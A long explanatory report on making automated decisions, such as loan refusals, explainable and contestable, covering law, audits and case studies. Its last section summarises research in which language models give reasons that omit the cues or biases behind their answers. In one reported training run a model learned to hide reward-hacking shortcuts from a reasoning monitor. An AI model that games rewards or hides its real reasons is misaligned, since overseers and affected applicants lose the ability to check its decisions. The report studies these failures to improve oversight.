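- **A moderate number of errors.** Gaming and copying may be real concerns. But if errors fall much more heavily on one group, or mostly go in one direction without a good reason, the organisation should have to justify the pattern or disclose more.

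The error profile can also show that an excuse is weak. If a lender's model already approves many people who default, the lender cannot easily claim that its main concern is preventing undeserved approvals.

This test relies on knowing which decisions were wrong. The US hospital software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an error profile based on cost could have looked fair. Cofone and Strandburg want errors measured against the ideal decision, but organisations will often use whatever labels they have, and lenders have no labels for the people they refused. They reply that an organisation unable to estimate its errors has failed a minimum standard for important decisions, and that differences in outcomes can prompt questions in the meantime.

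Honest organisations will sometimes fail the test too. As Chouldechova showed, an imperfect model generally produces unequal error rates when the groups' base rates differ. This is less of a problem if the organisation only has to explain itself, as intended. The proposal also relies on the assumption that telling the public or an oversight body leads to accountability. But in the Robodebt case, the government kept using the method after a tribunal member ruled against it.

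### Giving each role what it needs

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that the useful question is what to disclose, to whom and when. At Ana's lender, the answer might look like this.

| Role | Main questions | Information to provide | Information to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Why was I refused? Are my records right? What can I do? | Main reasons, the data held about her, how to appeal | Other people's data, the full model |
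| Loan officer | When should I distrust the score? | Intended uses, known weaknesses, error rates | Code, unrelated customers' records |
| Auditor | Does the system work fairly, and did staff use it properly? | Logs, group data and access to the model, under a duty of confidentiality | Nothing relevant to the audit |
| Public | Should the lender be using this system? | Purpose, data sources, outcomes and error rates by group | Personal data, details that are easy to exploit |

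Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, offer a way to check whether such an arrangement gives people enough. They define a system as transparent to a role if the information available to that role can answer its legitimate questions. They describe a role as

R = ⟨Q, S, V⟩.

Q is the set of questions that someone in a given role needs answered. S is what that person knows about how the process works, and V is what they can see of actual cases. Roughly, S and V answer a question if every version of the process consistent with them would give the same answer. If Ana had the lender's formula but could not see the data the lender held about her, she would know how it scored people but not why she got 45.

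The researchers applied this to a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews job applicants by chat. Software scores most applicants' answers and human evaluators score the rest, but the results don't show which applicants were scored by humans. This matters because the software scores each answer separately, while the evaluators take earlier answers into account.

In one of the researchers' examples, a rejected applicant appeals, and the person handling the appeal sees that the applicant got low scores for several competent answers. The scores look wrong, but the handler can't tell whether a person or the software gave them, or how. The supplier would have to pass on a record of how each score was produced, because better wording would not provide that information.

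Brännström and colleagues also compared the municipality's existing process with three ways of adding the tool. If the AI ranking alone decided who got an interview, the hiring manager could not properly take responsibility for rejecting applicants no member of staff had considered. But in the existing process, staff chose the shortlist in meetings without formally recording their reasons, so someone handling an appeal could not check from the records whether they had followed the procedure. The tool's records would make such a check partly possible if the municipality used the tool's scores in choosing the shortlist.

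These are the researchers' own judgements about one case. They interviewed staff of the municipality and the supplier, so the questions attributed to applicants are partly guesswork. The researchers deliberately did not consider whether people would understand the answers, which mattered in the experiments with loan decisions.

### Who checks the auditors

Telling people different things according to their role depends heavily on auditors, because they can see evidence that everyone else has to take on trust. They need to understand statistics and the field in which the organisation uses the model. They also need to run their own tests and compare the results with logs of real decisions, in case the system behaves differently under test.

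Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that auditors create another principal-agent problem, because an auditor whom the lender chooses and pays may want to be hired again. They suggest using government agencies to examine private companies, considering who funds independent auditors, and giving groups that inspect systems on other people's behalf a legal duty of loyalty to those people. They see these problems as serious but familiar.

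Environmental regulation offers some evidence about how to get accurate audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced pollution.

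A financial regulator could assign auditors to lenders in the same way, pay them from a levy on the industry and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The second team could check past decisions only if the lender had kept the version of the model that made each one and the data it used.

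## What the law requires and how it is enforced

If Ana lived in the European Union, she could demand an explanation of why she was refused credit, and the lender could not withhold it simply by calling its formula a trade secret. Lawyers argued for years about whether this right existed, until the EU's highest court confirmed it in February 2025. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s when they refuse credit. Enforcing rights like these can take years.

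### A right that only the preamble named

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

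Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask an organisation whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, not in either article. This recital, a paragraph of the preamble, mentions a right to obtain an explanation of the decision. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not create rights by themselves.

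*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how scholars disagreed over whether the GDPR gave people a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed. National courts tended towards the narrower view. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal required a company to disclose only how much each factor counted across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. People could therefore get a global explanation of the system but not a local explanation of their own case. A global explanation can leave out the main reason for an individual decision. For example, a model may rely mostly on income overall but refuse a particular applicant because of her credit history.

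### When a score is already a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first had to decide whose decision the law covered. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase data she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

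SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed that it had made no decision. If the court had accepted this argument, perhaps nobody would have had to explain the score, because the lender, which had made a decision, generally would not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that a score is an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that when a score was too low, banks almost always refused the loan. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which an organisation can break even if the person affected never invokes it. A credit agency whose scores have this much influence must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions.

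The German court doubted that the country's law on credit scoring provided a valid exception. That law forbids scores calculated only from address data, and people must be told beforehand if their address will be used at all. Ana's lender would meet the first condition because its formula also includes income and tenure, but it would have had to tell her that it was going to use her address.

The words "draws strongly" still leave organisations some room to avoid Article 22. Suppose a loan officer reads Ana's file as well as her score, and often approves people who fall below the cut-off. The refusal might then count as the officer's own decision and fall outside Article 22. If the officer accepts every recommendation without looking, Article 22 should still apply. A court would need records of how often officers departed from the score to tell these situations apart.

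### What the organisation has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what people are entitled to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her a poor credit risk. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, contradicting the assessment the phone company had acted on.

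In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h). CK asked Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make the agency comply. The council refused, saying that the agency had done enough, although it had sent her nothing more. She went back to court, and the judge appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert listed four things:

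- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see scores the agency had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the information was true.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the organisation used and how. The court based this on the right to contest a decision, which people cannot use effectively without knowing the reasons for the decision.

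The court suggested that an organisation could meet this duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the court said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. An organisation also cannot avoid the duty by saying that its system is too complicated to explain.

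If the lender told Ana only that she would have got the loan with more time in her job, it would probably not meet the ruling's requirement to make clear which of her data it used, including her postcode. Sending her the lender's formula with a short note might be acceptable, since the court objected to complex formulas that people cannot understand, and this one has only three terms.

Organisations that use black boxes could have more trouble with the words "actually applied", because a post-hoc explanation may only approximate the procedure. The court did not discuss such explanations or say how closely they must match the procedure.

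Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide such cases in advance. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Wisconsin judges in *Loomis* had to rule on COMPAS without learning how it worked, whereas a European judge can insist on seeing the method. But the judge may still withhold some of it from the person, and would need expertise, or an expert's help, to tell whether the explanation is accurate.

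The ruling did not end CK's case, because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to apply it, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). By the time of the ruling, more than five years had passed since the Austrian court first ruled that the agency had failed to inform her.

### Newer rights for borrowers and others

Two newer EU laws also give people a right to an explanation, even when the decision is not fully automated. The Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries have had to apply through national law since 20 November 2026, covers any credit check that involves automated processing of personal data. The AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring.

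| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated decisions with significant effects, including scores that others draw strongly on | Credit checks that involve automated processing | Decisions with significant effects that use a listed high-risk system, if the person believes they harm their health, safety or fundamental rights |
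| Who must explain | The organisation that made the decision or score | The lender | The deployer |
| What they must explain | How they used the person's data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements |
| Other rights in the same provisions | Human intervention, giving a point of view, contesting the decision | Giving a point of view, asking for a review | None |

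Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, treats the three rights in the credit directive (to an explanation, to express a point of view and to a review) as forms of human intervention. Ana would keep all three even if a loan officer were involved, so she would no longer have to prove that the officer had merely followed the score.

The directive also limits the data lenders can use. According to a summary by the European Parliament, lenders must rely on relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not use data from social networks. Ana could argue that her neighbours' defaults are not part of her own financial circumstances, but the lender would reply that they help predict whether she will repay.

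The directive protects an applicant more when a lender wrongly approves her than when it wrongly refuses her. The paragraph just before the one on automated checks, as reproduced on the legal website Lawplayer, bars a lender from cancelling a loan because its assessment was faulty, unless the borrower knowingly hid or falsified information. An applicant who is wrongly refused can ask for a review, but the directive does not promise her the loan.

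The AI Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Górski concludes that credit applicants will rely on the directive instead. Article 86 could matter more to job applicants. If a recruiter rejects someone after looking at an AI ranking, the decision may not be automated enough for the GDPR to apply, but the applicant could still ask under Article 86 what part the ranking played. Article 86's wording closely fits Busuioc's point that organisations must account for how they used a model's output as well as for the output itself.

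### Whether the right in the AI Act already applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The postponed rules will apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. They will apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

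Article 86 was not postponed. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, delays the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, confirms that provisions that had not been postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, people have had this right since then.

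The postponed sections, however, include the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. A person seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that legislators could have said so if they wanted to delay it. The second argument seems slightly better because it gives the August 2026 date some effect, but the text does not rule out the first.

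Even if the right exists, people may not know they can use it. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for the separate duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them. During that period, a rejected job applicant might be entitled to ask about an AI ranking without anyone having to tell her that there was one.

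As its title shows, the July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changes only the AI Act and two other laws, on aviation and machinery. It does not change the GDPR, so any change to Article 22 would need separate legislation, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

### Whether people are owed a justification

None of these laws defines what a good explanation contains. Górski argues that the output of today's explanation methods usually isn't a good explanation. A bank that tells a customer that her age contributed 40% to its decision to turn her down may have met a formal requirement, but she can do little with the figure. Górski calls this kind of formal compliance a "regulatory fiction".

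The argument depends on a distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or mood, but the written judgment has to set out the facts, the relevant law and the reasoning that connects them, and nobody expects it to describe the judge's brain activity. Górski thinks that explanation methods offer something closer to a description of brain activity, and that customers are entitled to the equivalent of the written judgment.

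Górski also compares a credit score to expert evidence in court. Polish judges usually follow the experts they consult, but they cannot justify a ruling just by citing the expert's opinion. In the same way, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal just by saying that the score was too low. It should state the facts it relied on, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and why those facts led to a refusal under those rules.

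Some of the support comes from studies in which Górski and colleagues showed lawyers explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP. The lawyers were unsure what to make of passages the software had highlighted as important, because they were used to working with facts and arguments. This is evidence that people outside machine learning find raw output hard to use, but it does not show that a plain-language version would be useless.

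The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why a decision needs a justification as well as an explanation. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software used to look for fraud treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors. Officials could have accurately told a family that its nationality had raised its risk score. That would have explained the score without giving an acceptable reason for using nationality.

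There is also a good case for reading the law more narrowly. The GDPR refers to the "logic involved" in a decision, which suggests a description of how the system works. Some lawyers call the broader interpretation "creative". Courts have tried to protect companies' commercial interests, and several have held that people do not need enough information to recalculate their own scores. Unlike a judge, a private lender generally needs no legal ground for declining to do business with someone, as long as it does not discriminate or break another specific rule.

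A justification can also be convincing without being true. The lender could tell Ana that it refused her because she had only recently started her job, cite its lending policy, and never mention the postcode. Górski describes justification as persuasive by nature, and suggests that language models might one day write justifications from case data and the output of explanation methods. Without some check on what the decision model did, using language models this way could make fairwashing easier.

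In the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, which Górski does not discuss, the court agreed that technical detail is not enough and that people need information they can use to contest a decision. It required the organisation to explain the procedure it actually applied, but not to show that the procedure was reasonable. Ana would learn that her postcode had counted against her. To make the lender defend its use of postcodes, she would probably have to rely on discrimination law or on the credit directive's limits on data.

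### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires much less than Górski would like, but it applies to every refusal of credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, require lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell them how to obtain those reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, so telling Ana "You scored 45 and we require 60" would not be enough.

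The reasons can be very short, though. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it could write "length of employment" without saying that Ana's was too short. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

Lenders have some choice over how to rank the reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to do it for a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just qualified. With the same figures as before for the share of applicants who have each feature, and counting scores of 60 and 65 as only just qualifying, Ana's results would be:

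| Compared with | Postcode | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −17.5 | −10 |
| Applicants who only just qualified | −15.2 | −20 |

Ana's postcode is the main reason in the first comparison, and her short time in the job is in the second. All the applicants who only just qualified had been in their jobs for a long time, and 39% of them lived in the marked postcodes, compared with 30% of all applicants. Ana's lender should list both factors, since both clearly counted against her. When a model uses dozens of features and there is room for only four reasons, the choice of comparison could determine whether an applicant is told that her postcode counted against her.

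This method works easily for a model that adds up points. For a black box, the lender first needs a feature attribution, and different attribution methods can identify different features as most important. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The duty to give reasons did not change, because it comes from the statute and the regulation, but lenders lost a clear official statement that complexity does not excuse them from it. The CJEU had made a similar ruling three months before the withdrawal.

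The states can add rules of their own. Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, is due to apply from January 2027.

### The fine on Uber

Regulators can act on behalf of people who would struggle to bring a case alone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for the way it suspended drivers. The case began when a human rights group passed complaints from 171 drivers in France to the French authority. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

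The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, summarises the Dutch authority's findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system temporarily deactivated a driver's account, without human involvement, if it flagged the driver for suspected fraud or if customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22 by making these decisions automatically, and Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about them.

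Uber's €825 million fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). Uber said it strongly disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It also said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. The Dutch authority accepts that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

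The authority punished Uber for leaving people out of the process and for giving drivers too little information. It did not need to establish how the fraud detection worked or how often it was wrong, which made the case easier to prove. However, this also means a company could comply while using an inaccurate model, as long as a person reviewed the results. In the hospital experiment described earlier, clinicians often followed a biased model's bad advice, so a reviewer offers limited protection unless they have the time, information and authority to disagree.

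The penalty came long after the harm. The European Data Protection Board places the incidents between 2018 and 2022, although Gore-Langton gives 2020 to 2022. Drivers whom Uber wrongly suspended lost income immediately, and because a fine does not compensate them, they would have to claim damages separately.

### How organisations respond to challenges

Pi and colleagues studied what happened in 43 cases from around the world in which people challenged AI systems. They searched news reports, earlier research and a database of AI incidents, and kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. They traced each dispute through court documents, official statements and press coverage. Organisations usually resisted, in six main ways.

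| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday, whose software screens job applicants, said that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the hiring decisions |
| Denying or playing down harm | The self-driving car company Cruise at first left key details out of a report to regulators about a car that had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restricting who can bring a challenge | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, said that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
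| Defending the algorithm | Britain's prime minister called the system that set students' A-level grades in 2020 "robust" |
| Avoiding scrutiny | The US health insurer UnitedHealth tried to limit what it had to disclose about its algorithm in a class action |
| Making small concessions or delaying | Arkansas adjusted home-care hours for individuals who sued, while resisting changes to the system as a whole |

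These tactics often failed in the end. Courts rejected Workday's and Clearview's arguments, and the British government withdrew the grades. But challengers had to spend time and money overcoming each tactic, and they usually had much less of both than the organisation they were challenging.

Some organisations also blamed the people who used their systems. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest a pregnant woman for a crime she had not committed, the police chief blamed poor investigative work. UnitedHealth said that its algorithm only advised the people who made decisions. Such statements can be true, but they show how an organisation can also blame the human in the process, whom the GDPR treats as a safeguard.

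An explanation was seldom enough to decide a case. Pi and colleagues identify five things that affected the outcome:

1. whether people could trace a clear harm to a particular organisation;
2. whether they had allies and publicity;
3. how much it would cost the organisation to change, and whether it had an alternative;
4. whether anyone could enforce a ruling;
5. how the challengers presented the problem.

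The A-level dispute ended within the year because the harm was obvious, many students were angry, and the government could easily use another method. Clearview, by contrast, has largely avoided paying fines from several European regulators by arguing that it has no base or customers in the EU.

The researchers chose well-documented cases, most of which had attracted publicity, so the study cannot show how often each tactic occurs or how often challenges succeed. It is less likely to include disputes that organisations settled quickly or quietly, or that people abandoned early.

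One of the longest cases shows the limits of a right to information. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for people receiving care through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When some recipients challenged cuts to their budgets, the state said the formula was a trade secret. The recipients argued instead that Idaho had given them no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts, much as the Houston teachers did over their scores. They won, and in 2017 they secured a court order for a replacement. Fourteen years after the dispute began, the state had still not fully introduced the new system.

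## Language models that give reasons for their decisions

Suppose Ana's lender replaces its formula with a large language model. A loan officer pastes in her application and asks for a decision with reasons. The model recommends refusing her, and writes that she has not been in her job long enough for the lender to rely on her income. The model might have approved the same application under a different name, so the stated reason may not fully explain the refusal. It still looks like what the law requires lenders to provide, and it reads much more like a justification than "time in job: −10" does.

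A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, by predicting what should come next. It produces its reasons the same way it produces its decision, so they may not report what caused the decision. Developers often have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain of thought, mainly because this makes it better at hard problems. The reasoning can influence the decision, because the model takes in what it has written so far before adding each word. But it also takes in Ana's name and address each time, and these can influence the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

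### Changing one detail

Researchers can check whether a language model's reasons leave out a detail that affected its decision, even if they can't see inside the model. They give it the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name, and compare the decisions. If the decision changes, they look for that detail in the model's reasons.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues applied this kind of test to chain of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer or worked examples whose right answer was always (A). The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers that almost never mentioned the cue. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) treats this as the founding result for modern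 language models.

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Its paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used hints such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. Some reasoning models have written that they saw no hint in the question while using it to answer.

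Researchers can also test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones without giving it a hint. They can ask whether one river is longer than another, and then whether the second is longer than the first. If the model answers yes both times, with a different argument for each, it has probably fitted the arguments to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats such contradictions as signs of unfaithful reasoning, and finds that reasoning models are more faithful than others, but not entirely so. Researchers have also cut a chain of thought short or put a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on what it had written.

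*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any readable account of such a large calculation has to omit something, and the steps it does report may still have contributed to the answer. This matters less to Ana, because if another name would have got her the loan, a list of true reasons that omits her name leaves out the one she most needs to know.

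*Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a second standard called monitorability, meaning whether someone reading the reasoning could catch a problem. A model's reasoning can appear faithful and still fail this standard because it omits key factors.

### Screening job applicants

Companies already use language models to screen job applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés and asked whether to interview the candidates, changing only the signs of race or sex, such as names. Each prompt also included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

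In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the racial gap for the model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across all the models and settings, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers removed Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

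Asking models to reason before answering reduced the racial gap only in some settings. When leading commercial models answered just yes or no, including Meta's details in the prompt produced a gap of 6 to 9 points. When the models reasoned first, the gap was no longer measurable, but it returned once the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tested its system without that instruction could have wrongly concluded that it was fair.

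Karvonen and Marks searched the models' justifications for keywords and had another language model review them. They found no mention of race or sex, even in settings where the models chose candidates of different races or sexes at clearly different rates. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning did not mention either in any of these cases.

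Karvonen and Marks suggest that faithfulness depends on the task. If a model has to work through a hard problem to solve it, its written steps may well reflect how it got the answer. But most résumés contain something to praise and something to criticise, so a model screening them can easily write a neutral-sounding case for either decision.

### Editing the model instead of instructing it

The same researchers then tried changing how the models process résumés. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks took the average activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between them to find a direction that tracks race. They found one for sex in the same way. As the model read each résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

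v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Here v is the activation and v′ is the edited version. The direction u is a list of numbers scaled to length 1, v · u measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint.

Suppose v · u averages 4 for one group and 2 for the other, so b is 3. The formula lowers a résumé with a value of 4.4 by 1.4 and raises one with a value of 1.7 by 1.3. Both end up at 3, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart.

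In realistic settings where instructions had failed, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually to below 1, in all four open models that the researchers edited. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented texts. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

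Someone still has to choose which characteristics to neutralise, and the study covered only Black and white candidates and men and women. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer usually does not have if it uses a commercial model over the internet.

### Biases that nobody thought to test

Besides obvious candidates such as race and sex, a model may respond to details that nobody suspects. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such details in hiring, lending and university admissions. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests details that might matter. The system then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the detail and one that removes or reverses it, and compares the tested model's decisions. It reports an unmentioned bias if the detail has a statistically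 significant effect and the model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision differs between the two versions.

Some decisions may flip by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The system therefore checks whether more decisions flip in one direction than in the other. Suppose 2,500 loan applications each come in two versions that differ only in the applicant's religion. In 222 pairs, the model approves only the version with a minority religion, and in 130 pairs it approves only the other. The effect is

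(222 − 130) / 2,500 = 3.7 percentage points.

If religion made no difference, about 176 of the 352 flips would go each way, and the count in either direction would rarely exceed about 195 by chance.

The counts are invented, but the researchers found an effect of this size for Claude Sonnet 4. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant but as acceptable for the other because of good credit.

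The table gives the unmentioned biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in lending, among seven models.

| Detail | Applicants favoured | Models affected | Size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Command of English | More proficient | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Tone of the application | More formal | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnicity | Minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Religion | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |

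In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points. One model also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description included nothing about languages.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect, and leave users to decide whether it is unfair. A lender might defend a preference for clear English, though it could disadvantage recent immigrants. The altered applications may differ in ways the researchers did not intend. They discarded 42% of the suggested details for this reason, but some faulty comparisons may have remained. To test the method, they told a model to favour certain applicants and either hide or state the preference. The method detected 85% of the hidden preferences and correctly excluded all the stated ones.

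Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed much more in its reasoning than the other models did. It mentioned one detail related to race in 67.5% of responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But the study counts a detail as mentioned even if it is dismissed as irrelevant, as an applicant's background often was in Grok's reasoning about loans. Such a dismissal could reassure a loan officer even if the background had affected the decision, which can only be checked by comparing decisions.

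The same randomness makes it harder for an individual to challenge a decision. If Ana resubmitted her application under another name and got the loan, the name might have made the difference, or the model might have approved her anyway on a second attempt. To find out, she would have to submit both versions repeatedly, which could soon use up the 50 altered applications in Stewart's proposal.

### Penalising what the model writes

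When a model's reasoning mentions something objectionable, developers may want to train the model to stop writing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally did something similar.

Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well on a task. Models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Google penalized such shortcuts, and in one training run it mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Over that run, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

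Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run, after Google stopped exposing the reasoning to the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had caused the drop in mentions.

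The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any model Google released, and it concerns cheating on tasks, not discrimination. Google still cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A rule that rewards acceptable-sounding reasons could have a similar effect. If a regulator fined lenders whenever a model's reasons mentioned an applicant's neighbourhood, a lender could train its model until neighbourhoods disappeared from the reasons, and the model might still refuse the same people. This would be fairwashing, even if nobody at the lender intended it, and the regulator would lose a useful clue. The regulator would do better to base any penalty on tests of the decisions themselves.

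A lender still has to control what it tells applicants. It could keep the model's reasoning for auditors, without penalising it, and write the letter to the applicant separately. *Lie to Me* cites research suggesting that a model's reasoning drafts may be more faithful than the answers it shows users. The lender would then have to check the letter against tests of what changes the model's decisions.

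### Reading the model's internal activity

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If models can solve more hard problems without written steps, there is less reason to trust that the steps they do write reflect how they got their answers.

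Lindsey's team at Anthropic works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations into ordinary language. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the original.

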